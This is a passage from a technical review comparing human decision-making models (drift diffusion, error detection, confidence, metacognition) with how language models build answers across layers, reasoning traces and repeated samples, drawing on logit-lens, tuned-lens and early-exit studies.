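| 2 | 3 | −1 | 2% | 76% | 0.98 |

When y is below zero, the evidence favours the other answer, and the person has good reason to think they made a mistake. Suppose they change their answer if y is below zero after one unit of time. Of 1,000 decisions, about 881 are correct at first and 119 are wrong. The person corrects 60 of the errors and changes 20 of the correct answers to wrong ones, which raises accuracy from 88% to 92%.

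How much the extra time helps depends on why the error occurred. Yeung and Summerfield point out that researchers who study error detection usually give people easy tasks under time pressure. In these tasks the drift is strong and the bound is low, so contrary evidence arrives quickly and people nearly always notice their mistakes. Researchers who study confidence prefer difficult displays, where people are often unsure but seldom certain that they were wrong. In the model, at a drift of 0.2, one unit of extra time gives an AUROC of only 0.61.

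At zero drift, later evidence is just noise and can't show whether a guess was lucky. Later evidence can still help distinguish a guess from a well-founded answer. After one unit of time, y averages 1 for a guess and 2 for a correct answer with a drift of 1, and the AUROC between the two is 0.76. But if the drift points towards a false belief, as in the Sydney example, further evidence tends to confirm the error.

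Experiments support the idea that people use later evidence. Rabbitt's participants caught fewer of their errors when the stimulus was very brief, or when the next one followed soon after the response. In three experiments, *Post choice information integration* (2015) varied how much perceptual information was available after the choice, and this changed how well confidence separated correct answers from errors. Brain recordings in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* show that accumulation continues after the stimulus has gone, so it doesn't require new input.

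### Changes of mind

Such leftover evidence can reverse a choice. Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, asked three people to judge whether dots were moving left or right and answer by moving a handle to a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. On some trials, the hand set off towards one target and then curved to the other. Most of these changes corrected an error, and all three people's final choices were more accurate than their initial ones.

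The researchers estimated that seeing the dots and starting the movement together took 300 to 400 milliseconds, so the last dots on the screen came too late to influence the first choice. To test whether these dots caused the changes of mind, they measured random fluctuations in the motion on each trial. Early fluctuations tended to agree with the first choice, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds were barely related to it. When people changed their minds, however, the late fluctuations favoured the final choice. This makes it less likely that people had only reconsidered old evidence or corrected a slip of the hand.

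To maximise accuracy, people would have to wait for all the late evidence and then go with the sign of x. They would then change their minds more often than the participants did, and only at the end of the evidence stream. A model with a second bound fitted better. In this model, x has to cross zero after the first choice and reach a change-of-mind bound before a deadline, or the first choice stands. Resulaj and colleagues suggest that people demand this extra evidence because redirecting a moving hand takes effort.

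The model also explains why changes of mind after errors were most frequent at intermediate motion strengths. Weak motion rarely pushes the accumulated evidence, x, as far as the second bound, and strong motion rarely leads to an error. Resulaj and colleagues say their model would need to be extended to cover changes of mind that depend on retrieving something from memory, which include most second thoughts about a quiz question.

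### Correcting an error and noticing it

People can correct an error without noticing that they made one. Yeung and Summerfield describe corrections that come within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the error, sometimes even when people have been told not to make them. Deliberately reporting an error takes longer than correcting it, and distraction and old age impair reporting more. *Error Cancellation During Early Task Performance* cautions that the earlier evidence for rapid cancellation comes from hasty slips in highly practised tasks.

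Electrodes on the scalp pick up two signals after an error. The error-related negativity appears within about 100 milliseconds of the response, and the error positivity usually peaks between 200 and 600 milliseconds after it. In one experiment that Yeung and Summerfield review, people had to look away from a target that appeared on a screen. They corrected all their errors but noticed only half of them. The error-related negativity was equally large whether or not they noticed the error, but the error positivity was clear only when they did.

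Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, argue that the error positivity is itself the accumulation of evidence after a choice. They cite an experiment in which people pressed a button as soon as they realised they had made an error. The signal rose more steeply when people realised sooner, reached about the same height before each button press, and peaked close to the time of the press. An accumulator with a bound would show all three patterns. When experimenters gave people a reason to report errors more cautiously, the signal was larger for the errors they did report, which is consistent with a higher bound.

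The error positivity also grows with people's certainty that they were wrong, but in the main study of this relationship, it was about equally large for choices that people rated "probably correct" and "certainly correct". A reanalysis found the expected difference in a slightly later time window, but the researchers hadn't chosen that window in advance, and Desender and colleagues leave the question open. Nobody has convincingly located the signal's source in the brain or found single neurons that behave the same way.

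The signal rises strongly when the choice was probably wrong and hardly at all when it was probably right. If it simply continued the first decision's running total for "left" against "right", evidence in favour of the choice should change it too. Desender and colleagues conclude that the brain starts adding up evidence for an error after the choice, and that this may include sources the first decision did not use, such as conflict between competing responses.

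Electrodes inside the brain give more precise recordings. Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, studied 24 patients with epilepsy who had such electrodes for medical reasons. The patients judged moving dots, answered with a computer mouse and rated their confidence from 0 ("sure incorrect") to 100 ("sure correct"). The researchers took the start of the mouse movement as the moment of decision, but the dots stayed on the screen after that, so the patients could keep gathering evidence.

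Goueytes and colleagues fitted a race model to the behaviour of 15 patients. For 13 of them, the model fitted better when evidence kept accumulating after the decision than when it stopped there. The fitted confidence readout came 0.30 seconds after the decision on average. Patients with a later readout gave confidence ratings that better separated correct choices from errors, with a correlation of 0.73. Overall, the ratings separated them only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.59.

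Brain activity related to decision speed was strongest before the choice in the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, and after the choice in the insula, a region deeper in the brain. However, activity differed between correct choices and errors at only 6 of the 102 recording sites that responded to the stimulus. The researchers therefore based their main analysis on correct trials, so the recordings are better evidence about degrees of confidence than about how the brain detects errors.

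### When people discount later evidence

Accumulating more evidence corrects errors only if people give proper weight to evidence against their first choice. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues tested whether confidence interferes with this weighting in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (2020). In three studies, 28, 23 and 25 participants watched moving dots, chose a direction and rated their confidence. They then saw a second set of dots and made a final choice. The second set always moved in the same direction as the first, so anyone who had chosen wrongly could use it to correct the mistake.

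The researchers altered the first display, which made people slightly more confident without changing their accuracy. The more this raised a participant's confidence, the less often that person changed their mind (the correlation was −0.69 in the first study). Confident people could have a good reason to change their minds less often, because they already have strong evidence and need a lot to outweigh it. In a drift diffusion model of the second decision, this would shift the starting point towards the first choice. A bias in how people process the new evidence would change the drift rate instead. The best of ten models included both effects, and the effect on drift was larger.

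Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields (magnetoencephalography) supported the same interpretation. Rollwage and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the first choice from brain activity, then applied it while participants watched the second set of dots. After a confident choice, the neural evidence built up readily if the dots confirmed the choice, but hardly at all if they contradicted it. This bias would greatly reduce error detection. In the table above, half of all errors have y below zero after one unit of time, but only 16% would if the drift after an error fell from 1 to 0.

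People can also be underconfident. Katyal and Fleming (2026), in *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence*, combined data from 1,447 people who made simple choices online. Those with more symptoms of anxiety were less confident, and the gap was wider among people who took longer to rate their choices. In the researchers' model, anxious people accumulated negatively biased evidence about their own performance after each choice. Women were also less confident than men on average, but this gap was smaller among people who took longer. More time to reflect can therefore make confidence more or less accurate, depending on the evidence people accumulate during that time.

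### A second signal

Fleming and Daw propose a more general theory of what they call second-order confidence, in which confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the choice. One internal signal, X_act, determines the choice, and another, X_conf, informs confidence. The two may come from different parts of the brain or from the same part at different times, and their noise is partly shared. In this theory, people judge their own choice much as they would judge somebody else's. They consider how likely each answer is given X_conf, and how likely they would have been to make this choice if it were correct.

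For example, let the stimulus be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let both signals have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between the two noises. Suppose X_conf is exactly 0, so that it favours neither answer. Confidence in the choice is then

Φ(√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

With ρ = 0, confidence is 84%, because the choice is independent evidence, like the opinion of another observer who is right 84% of the time. With ρ = 0.6, confidence is 69%, close to the value of about 0.7 in Fleming and Daw's simulation. With ρ = 1, confidence is 50%, because the two signals are identical and the choice adds no information.

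Continued accumulation is a special case of this theory. If x retains all the evidence that led to the choice and only adds to it, a person who knows the latest value of x learns nothing more from knowing what they chose. But if some of the earlier evidence fades, or the readout adds noise, knowing the choice does help. In either form, the theory allows confidence below 50%. It also implies that errors are harder to detect the more noise the two signals share, because a check affected by the same noise tends to repeat the mistake. First-order, post-decision and second-order models all produce the folded-X pattern in Fleming and Daw's simulations.

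The second-order model differs from others in predicting that making a choice changes confidence, even without new evidence about the stimulus. Confidence ratings given after a choice should separate correct answers from errors better than ratings given before it, and should be lower on average. In an experiment that Fleming and Daw reanalysed, people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Their ratings were more informative after the decision than before it, but the drop in average confidence wasn't statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments in which people were better at judging their own performance when they had information about their action, though confidence dropped only in the second. But ratings given after a choice also come later, so further accumulation of evidence could explain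 part of the improvement.

### Measuring how well people judge themselves

Psychologists call the ability to judge one's own thinking metacognition. AUROC is an awkward measure of metacognition because it also depends on how well someone does the task. Task performance is often expressed as d′, the distance between the average impressions that two stimuli produce, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Someone with no bias towards either answer is correct with probability Φ(d′/2), which is 69% for d′ = 1 and 84% for d′ = 2. If they base their confidence perfectly on the same impression, their AUROC is 0.66 in the first case and 0.80 in the second, even though their metacognition is ideal in both. *How to measure metacognition* explains that at d′ = 0, correct answers are lucky guesses, so introspection cannot distinguish them from errors.

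Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ at which an ideal first-order observer's confidence would separate correct answers from errors as well as the participant's does. Metacognitive efficiency, or the M-ratio, is meta-d′ divided by d′. Suppose someone answers 84% of trials correctly, so that d′ is 2, but their confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would have the same AUROC, so the person's meta-d′ is 1 and their efficiency is 0.5.

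*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* shows why the correction is useful. In a visual task, people with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex answered 66% of trials correctly, and healthy people answered 65% correctly. But the prefrontal group's average metacognitive efficiency was 0.46, compared with 0.88 in healthy people and 0.84 in people with temporal lobe damage. In a memory task, the prefrontal and healthy groups had similar efficiency, at 1.04 and 1.09.

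An efficiency above 1 should be impossible for a first-order observer, though estimation error can produce such values. Fleming and Daw say they often see values above 1 in real data, and that more evidence arriving after the choice, or a good second signal, would explain them.

The M-ratio can also make a hasty person appear to have better metacognition than a careful one. In the drift diffusion model, this happens because a low bound produces many premature errors, which are easy to detect from later evidence. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* (Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts, 2022), 32 people judged moving dots, with instructions to favour speed in some blocks and accuracy in others. Their average M-ratio was 0.74 under speed instructions and 0.51 under accuracy instructions.

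The researchers propose an alternative, the v-ratio, which is the drift rate after the decision divided by the drift rate before it. At a v-ratio of 0, later evidence is pure noise and the person can't detect errors. At 1, later evidence is as good as the evidence before the decision. The v-ratio didn't differ detectably between the two instructions. Katyal and Fleming report that it typically lies between 0 and 1, so people continue to learn after a choice but less efficiently than before it. In the example with a drift and a bound of 1, reducing the v-ratio from 1 to 0.5 lowers the AUROC after one unit of time from 0.92 to 0.76. Unlike the M-ratio, the v-ratio requires response times as well as ratings, and its accuracy depends on the accumulation model used to estimate it.

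## The view that layers act as decision time

The layers of a language model are the most obvious counterpart to time in a human decision. If support for an answer builds up over the layers as evidence builds up over time, it should grow early and steadily when the model knows the answer. When the model guesses, no candidate should lead clearly until the late layers. Known answers and guesses would then differ in how support develops across the layers, even if the final text were equally fluent.

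### The running score

The case for this view starts with the way layers add to the residual stream. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe this as an update, which can be written as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + f(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at the last position of the prompt after layer ℓ, and f(ℓ) is what that layer adds. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Illinois is", and the candidates are Springfield, the correct answer, and Chicago, the largest city. Let w be the output matrix's column for Springfield minus its column for Chicago, and let c be the factor by which the model rescales the final vector before computing the logits. After the last layer, L, the logit difference is

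D(L) = c w·h(0) + c w·f(1) + … + c w·f(L)

The product w·f(ℓ) is positive if the layer's update favours Springfield and negative if it favours Chicago. Stopping the sum after layer ℓ gives a running score, D(ℓ), which is the natural candidate for a decision variable. These invented figures show how it might develop in a model with six layers:

| Layer | Contribution | Running score |
|---|---|---|
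| Start | | −0.2 |
| 1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| 4 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| 5 | +1.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | +1.0 | 2.0 |

After layer 3, Springfield has only an 18% chance against Chicago, but by the end it has 88%. The parts of the drift diffusion model correspond to this process to different degrees:

| Drift diffusion model | Closest counterpart across layers | Is the counterpart real? |
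|---|---|---|
| Decision variable | Running score D(ℓ) | Yes, because the layers' contributions do add up |
| Drift rate | Average contribution per layer | Partly, because the average can change with depth |
| Starting bias | Score of the initial vector | Yes, but it reflects only the last token and perhaps its position |
| Noise | Differences between questions or wordings | No, because the same prompt always takes the same path |
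| Bound | None in a standard model | Only if someone adds an early-exit rule |

An open-weight language model suits this kind of analysis better than a person in one respect, because researchers can directly compute every contribution to the decision variable. Psychologists usually have to infer that variable from choices and response times, which don't reveal its scale, so they set the noise to 1. This is a standard constraint according to *CogFormer* (2026), an article on fitting such models.

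A more serious difference is that the language model has no noise. In the example, layers 2 and 3 push the score towards Chicago. In a drift diffusion model, such setbacks happen by chance and would come at other moments on another attempt at the same question. In the language model they would recur every time, so they more likely come from something the model has learned, such as a strong association between Illinois and Chicago.

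Unlike the coin tosses in Wald's test, the layers' contributions also aren't independent. A later layer can repeat what an earlier one wrote, so a score that doubles between two layers doesn't imply twice as much evidence. The running score is a true sum of the contributions, but whether they count as evidence depends on what the layers do.

### Reading the prediction at each layer

In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, a simple way to follow a prediction through a model. To use it on the Illinois question, one takes the vector at "is" after, say, layer 10, applies the model's final normalisation, multiplies the result by the output matrix and converts the logits to probabilities with softmax. This shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. *U-Space* (2026) describes this assumption as treating those layers as the identity. In GPT-2,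 an early language model from OpenAI, the predictions moved fairly steadily through the layers towards the final answer.

The logit lens works much less well on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. One reason is that later layers may add a similar amount to the vector whatever the prompt, which distorts the reading if the lens leaves it out. Another is that the model may represent the same information differently at different depths, while the output matrix fits only the last layer's format. The lens also rescales the vector separately at each layer, so an update that lengthens the vector without favouring either city shrinks the logit difference.

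As a result, the logit lens consistently gives some tokens too much probability and others too little. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias as the divergence between the lens's average predictions and the model's own. It was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

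This bias matters for the comparison with evidence accumulation. A rational person's belief can rise or fall as evidence comes in, but nobody should be able to predict which. If the lens gives "Springfield" too low a probability at layer 10 in every prompt, the rise by the last layer is predictable and doesn't reflect evidence about Illinois. Belrose and colleagues therefore warn against reading the lens's predictions as beliefs that change with new evidence.

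Their alternative, the tuned lens, first translates each layer's vector into the format of the last layer:

translated vector = A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)

The matrix A(ℓ) corrects for changes in format, and the vector b(ℓ) stands in for what later layers add on average. The researchers kept the language model fixed and trained A and b to match the lens's predictions to the model's final ones. Since the target was the model's own output and not the correct answer, training did not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacked. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. Removing the directions in the model's internal states that most influenced the lens also tended to change the model's output strongly.

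The tuned lens supports the idea of gradual build-up, since its predictions usually converge smoothly on the final output. Predictions also tend to settle in later layers for examples that the model takes longer to learn in training, which fits the idea that difficult questions need more processing. However, the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it should do better closer to the last layer, and some of the smoothness comes from the method itself. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that the tuned lens can skip intermediate steps, and that both lenses show what can be read from a layer, not what the model uses later.

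A newer method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one layer affects the model's final states on average, at both the current position and later ones. It is therefore better at showing what a model is working on than which token comes next. According to Barez and colleagues, it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model than most of those in this section. In its summary of earlier work, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the broad picture of gradual refinement has survived these changes in method. But it also describes a case in which more layers do harm, because false examples in a prompt derail the prediction only after a critical layer.

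### Early guesses and later corrections

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used the tuned lens to see what models predict before they have processed much of the prompt. Four open-weight models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, were given Wikipedia passages that broke off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", in more than 75% of cases after the first layer, but in only 33% after the last. About 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top prediction was a rare token, it nearly always changed.

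The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In the early layers, the model has not yet combined the words of the prompt or retrieved stored facts, so its best guess is a common word.

This resembles the starting bias of an accumulator. In Wald's test, the starting point is the log of the prior odds, so a token that is 1,000 times as common as another would start 6.9 units ahead. Specific evidence would have to overcome this lead before the rarer token could win.

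It is less certain that the bias comes from the model rather than the tuned lens. A forecaster who knows nothing about the prompt should give each token a probability equal to its usual frequency, so the most common tokens would always rank first, even though each is seldom right. A tuned lens reading an uninformative vector would do the same. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the bias arose because frequent tokens appeared too often in the lens's training. They trained another version in which the most frequent token counted towards updates a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early predictions, so a crude training artefact is unlikely. But the early layers may still contain no guess, only too little information for the lens to improve on token frequencies.

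Multiple-choice questions show another kind of bias, between answers that are all valid. The permitted options, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and the later layers then selected one of them. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Pythia-6.9B leaned towards A in the middle layers. When asked whether a text was positive or negative, it favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

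An experiment without any lens confirmed the two stages. The researchers took the model's internal state from a positive-or-negative question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an exam question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but at a late layer it answered "positive" or "negative". So the early layers seem to establish which answers are possible, and only the later ones correspond to the decision between them. A drift diffusion model fitted to all the layers would mix the two stages, whereas psychologists set aside some non-decision time for taking in the stimulus.

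The depth at which an answer first appears also depends on the kind of word. Articles such as "the" reached the top of the ranking around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. For facts with a one-token answer, the correct token appeared around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token appeared around layer 27 in Pythia, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The model makes most of the decision when it predicts the first token, because "New" makes "York" easy to predict. These averages cover only answers the model got right, so they don't show how guesses and known facts develop differently across layers.

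### Forward passes and human effort

If layers act as decision time, questions that slow people down might also take a model more layers to settle. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested this with 18 language models, from 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two image-recognition models. For 42 countries and US states, they paired the capital with a larger and better-known city, such as Springfield with Chicago. In 20 other pairs, such as Paris and Marseille, they did not expect the wrong city to compete with the capital.

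They used the logit lens to track the difference in log probability between the right and wrong answers. This equals the logit difference, since both probabilities have the same denominator. They derived two measures from how the difference changes across layers. "Change of mind" is the amount by which the difference recovers from its strongest preference for the wrong answer, counted only up to zero. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead. In the invented example above, the change of mind is 1.5 and the time to decision is layer 5.

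Both measures were generally higher when a tempting wrong answer competed with the right one. In OLMo-2 13B, the average score for the capitals first favoured the better-known city and then the capital, much like the example. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the better-known city throughout, and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout. Changes of mind were largest in mid-sized models, so a stronger model may show none on questions this easy. But the change-of-mind measure did not rise as expected in logic puzzles or in sentences that contradicted gender stereotypes.

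The researchers then compared the models with people in five tasks:

| Task | What people did | Human measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | Typed the answer | Accuracy, response time, pauses and corrections while typing |
| Recognising capitals | Chose between two cities | Accuracy, response time |
| Classifying animals | Clicked on a category, such as "mammal" for a whale | Accuracy, response time, path of the mouse |
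| Judging logical arguments | Chose "valid" or "invalid" | Accuracy, response time |
| Recognising distorted objects | Chose one of 16 categories | Accuracy, response time |

A question that is hard for people may also leave a model uncertain, so the model's final output alone could predict human difficulty. Hu and colleagues therefore began with a regression that used four properties of the final layer and their interactions: the entropy of its predictions (how widely they are spread), the rank of the correct answer, its log probability, and its lead over the wrong answer. They then added one measure of processing across layers at a time. These measures included the two above, sums over all layers, and the layer at which a quantity changed fastest.

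For each addition, they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the two regressions account for the data. Many additions improved the prediction, whether the starting regression used the last layer or the middle one. Others explained almost nothing, and there is no single figure for the overall gain. Larger models were better at predicting human accuracy and response times for recognising capitals and judging arguments, but worse for classifying animals.

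These results are the best evidence in this section that the path to an answer contains information the endpoint lacks, but they don't show that the models accumulate evidence. Classifying a whale might be hard for both people and models because text and experience associate whales with fish, even if people and models resolve the conflict differently. The study also measured people's accuracy and effort but not their confidence, so it doesn't establish whether the path reveals that a model is guessing. A later section covers direct tests of that question.

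### Fitting a random process to the layers

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, come closest to fitting a diffusion model to the layers. They cut Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of passages of 50 tokens, ran them through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium and recorded the vector at the last position after each layer. They then predicted a later vector from an earlier one:

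x(t + τ) = M x(t) + w

Here t is the starting layer and τ is the number of layers ahead. The matrix M rotates and stretches the vector in the same way for every passage, which plays the part of drift. The remainder, w, plays the part of noise. It was close to a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and its variance in each dimension was

α exp(λ(t + τ))

with α = 0.64 and λ = 0.18, so it grew by about 20% per layer. Simulations with a continuous version of this equation closely reproduced the spread of the real vectors.

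The same form fitted Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, though the final layer deviated sharply in the Mistral and Llama 3.2 models. It did not fit a version of GPT-2 with random weights, so the pattern comes from training and not just the architecture.

The fitted equation differs from a drift diffusion model in two important ways. First, its variance depends only on the layer being predicted, not on how far away the prediction started. In a random walk, errors add up, so predicting ten layers ahead is harder than predicting one. Second, its drift describes how all passages move on average, not movement towards one of two answers.

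Sarfati and colleagues stress that the paths are deterministic. The paths look noisy because they look at one token's vector without the rest of the prompt, which determines where the vector goes next. The paths of many different questions can therefore look like diffusion even though no single answer involves chance. Across layers, "noise" means the information an observer is missing, whereas noise in a person's decision can make the same person answer the same question differently.

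### Early exit as a bound

Early exit supplies the bound that a standard language model lacks. The program that checks the intermediate predictions needs a rule for when one is certain enough. One common rule looks at the gap between the two most probable tokens. Another uses the entropy,

E = −Σ p log p

which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The program stops when the gap exceeds a threshold or when the entropy falls below one.

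With only two possible answers, an entropy rule is equivalent to a pair of bounds on the logit difference. For example, an entropy below 0.325 means that one answer has a probability above 90%, so the logit difference must be above 2.2 or below −2.2. With more answers, an entropy rule can disagree with a rule based on the gap between the two highest probabilities. That gap is 20 percentage points both for probabilities of 60% and 40% and for probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, but the entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.33 in the second.

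A threshold creates the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as in people. In the Illinois example, a threshold of 1 would stop the model after layer 3 with the answer "Chicago", whereas a threshold of 1.8 would let it run to layer 6 and answer "Springfield". The lower threshold would use half as many layers but give the wrong answer.

*SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) itself draws the parallel with biological decisions, citing research on how neurons accumulate evidence to a threshold. The method applies to questions with a one-token answer, such as a letter or "yes". Every few layers, a small trained monitor estimates the entropy. Once it is low enough, the program sends only the first and last positions of the prompt through the remaining layers. The model keeps computing after this bound, but uses only what these two positions already contain, rather like a person who looks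 away from the dots but still has to process what they saw.

This readout recovered answers earlier than the logit lens. On ARC, a set of school science questions, LLaMA-7B's accuracy with SimLens rose above chance at layer 14 and matched the full model by layer 18. With the logit lens, accuracy began to rise only at layer 21. Across six tests with two older 7-billion-parameter models, SimLens averaged 68.4% accuracy at its best layer in each test, while direct decoding averaged 25.2% at the same layers. SimLens also recovered answers earlier in three newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, but its best accuracy was within about one percentage point of the logit lens's best.

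Stopping early saved little time. Averaged over the six tests, the complete early-exit method was 1.15 times as fast as the full model at the threshold with the best accuracy, and 1.40 times as fast when the researchers accepted a loss of up to one percentage point in accuracy. Even these gains require a task with a known answer format, since the method doesn't readily extend to longer texts. A later section examines whether early exit saves less time in newer models.

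The difference between layers 14 and 21 is also a problem for treating depth as time. The layer at which a model seems to decide depends heavily on the method used to read it, whereas a person's response time doesn't depend on the experimenter's theory of decisions. The shape of the accuracy curve is just as open to dispute. On the ARC questions, accuracy with SimLens was still at chance at layer 12, reached 65.5% by layer 16 and then rose only to about 70%. Either a quick build-up or a sudden commitment could produce averages like these. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) reports sudden commitment on multiple-choice questions, which a later section discusses.

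## The view that reasoning tokens and repeated samples act as decision time

Unlike layers, reasoning tokens and repeated samples can vary in number, so an answer can come early or late. They also add random noise, which a single forward pass lacks. On this view, an answer the model knows should win early and consistently, while a guess should need more tokens or samples, or never gain a clear lead.

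### Belief along a reasoning trace

To follow an answer as it forms, researchers can cut a trace after each sentence and force the model to answer at that point. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Sample*, do this for multiple-choice questions. They put each permitted answer after the partial trace and compute

score = (1/m) Σ log p(token)

where m is the number of tokens in the answer, and each probability depends on the question, the trace so far and the answer's earlier tokens. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing by m stops long answers from losing merely because they have more tokens. An answer of four tokens with a probability of 50% each has a total probability of only 6%, but it gets the same score as a one-token answer with a probability of 50%.

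Suppose the options for Australia's capital are Canberra and Sydney. The trace first says that Sydney is the largest city, then that the capital was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. The probability of Canberra might be 30% after the first sentence and 90% after the second. Its log odds would rise from −0.85 to 2.20, so the second sentence would add 3.04. The log odds act as the decision variable, and each sentence is a step. Each forced answer is a fixed-time decision, because the researcher chooses when the model answers.

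However, the sentences come from the model itself, so a trace is more like a calculation or a search through memory than watching dots. Mistakes also last longer than in the drift diffusion model, where later evidence tends to outweigh an unlucky fluctuation. A false sentence stays in the text and influences everything the model writes after it.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), stronger models often backtracked successfully when they continued reasoning from a weaker model's incorrect partial trace. When they had to answer immediately, they often repeated the weaker model's mistake. A forced answer therefore shows which answer the text favors at that point, which may differ from the one the model would reach if it kept reasoning.

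Xiong and colleagues used how a model's confidence changes during a reasoning trace to decide when a single trace is enough. After the model finishes a trace, a small network takes as input 32 features of each sentence, including the current confidence, its change since the previous sentence, its recent variability, and the number of hedges and logical connectives. The network estimates the probability that the answer is correct. If this exceeds a threshold, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise it draws more traces until enough of them agree, a method known as dynamic voting.

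The researchers trained the network on medical exam questions and tested it on those and three other question sets, adjusting only the threshold for each set. With GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, their method used 71.7% fewer tokens than full sampling of ten traces per question, and accuracy changed by −0.41 ± 0.58 percentage points. Compared with dynamic voting on every question, it used 36.6% fewer tokens, and accuracy changed by −0.31 ± 0.58 points. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B had noisier traces and saved less.

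A finished trace evidently contains information about whether its answer is right, but it is less clear that this information lies in how the model's belief changed along the way. The numerical features include the final confidence as well as the path to it, and the main comparisons don't separate the two. The wording of the trace was about as useful as the numbers. The method used an average of 884 tokens per question with numerical features alone, 911 with linguistic features alone, and 805 with both, at nearly the same accuracy. Because the network needs a finished trace, it can't serve as a bound on the reasoning itself and only decides whether to seek another answer.

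Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, examined which part of a reasoning trace is most informative about its correctness. They sampled 128 traces for each of 3,600 questions from a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model. At each token, they measured how strongly the model's prediction was concentrated on a few candidates, which indicates certainty about the next token, not directly about the answer. A network given only these measurements learned to separate correct traces from incorrect ones, and 64-token windows generally separated them better the closer they were to the end of the trace.

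An accumulator would show this pattern, because its later states include more evidence. But a model also tends to state its conclusion near the end, so the late windows may just pick up its certainty about the final answer. The network did better when it saw longer stretches, up to the last 2,048 tokens, and it beat a fixed summary of the same stretch at every length tested, which suggests that the path matters. Part of its advantage over the summary may come from training, since the network learned from labelled answers and the summary did not.

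### A diffusion model of reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a drift-diffusion equation to the reasoning itself. They recorded the final-layer vector h after each sentence in about 9,800 traces from eight open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Their equation is

dh = μ(h, Z) dt + B(h, Z) dW

As in the drift diffusion model, the first term is predictable movement and the second is noise. But here both terms depend on the current vector and on a hidden regime, Z, which can change from one sentence to the next.

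Carson and Reisizadeh added regimes because a single linear rule for predicting the next vector from the current one explained about 51% of the variance, and its errors fell into several clusters instead of scattering around one centre. With four regimes, the model explained about 68% of the variance in traces not used to fit it. They interpret the regimes as phases such as breaking down the problem, exploring, putting together an answer and getting stuck in a loop.

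This is better evidence for changing phases of reasoning than for accumulation towards a choice. The equation has no bound, and no direction in h represents one answer against another. Carson and Reisizadeh say that they model the process and do not predict the final answer. They also removed small movements between sentences before fitting, and the 40 dimensions in which they modelled the drift contain only about half of the variance. If the model samples its tokens, at least some of the noise is random. But as in the study of layers by Sarfati and colleagues, some of what the equation treats as noise is information that a single vector leaves out, such as the earlier text.

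### Fitting accuracy and length together

Psychologists fit accumulation models to choices and response times together, and statisticians have begun to treat accuracy and trace length in a similar way. The Latency-Response Theory model of Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapts a method from educational testing. It gives each language model an ability θ and a speed τ:

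P(correct) = Φ(aθ + b)

log(trace length) = ω − φτ + random error

A question with a higher b is easier, and one with a higher ω needs a longer trace. The parameters a and φ measure how strongly a question separates models by ability and by speed, respectively. The correlation between ability and speed across models is ρ.

Xu and colleagues fitted this to four sets of competition maths problems. They used open-weight models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without a worked example in the prompt, which gave 138 cases. The correlation was strongly negative in all four sets, so more capable models wrote longer traces, and it was stronger for harder sets. Using trace length also helped to predict which new questions a model would answer correctly, with a mean absolute error of 0.183, compared with 0.269 for a method that used accuracy alone.

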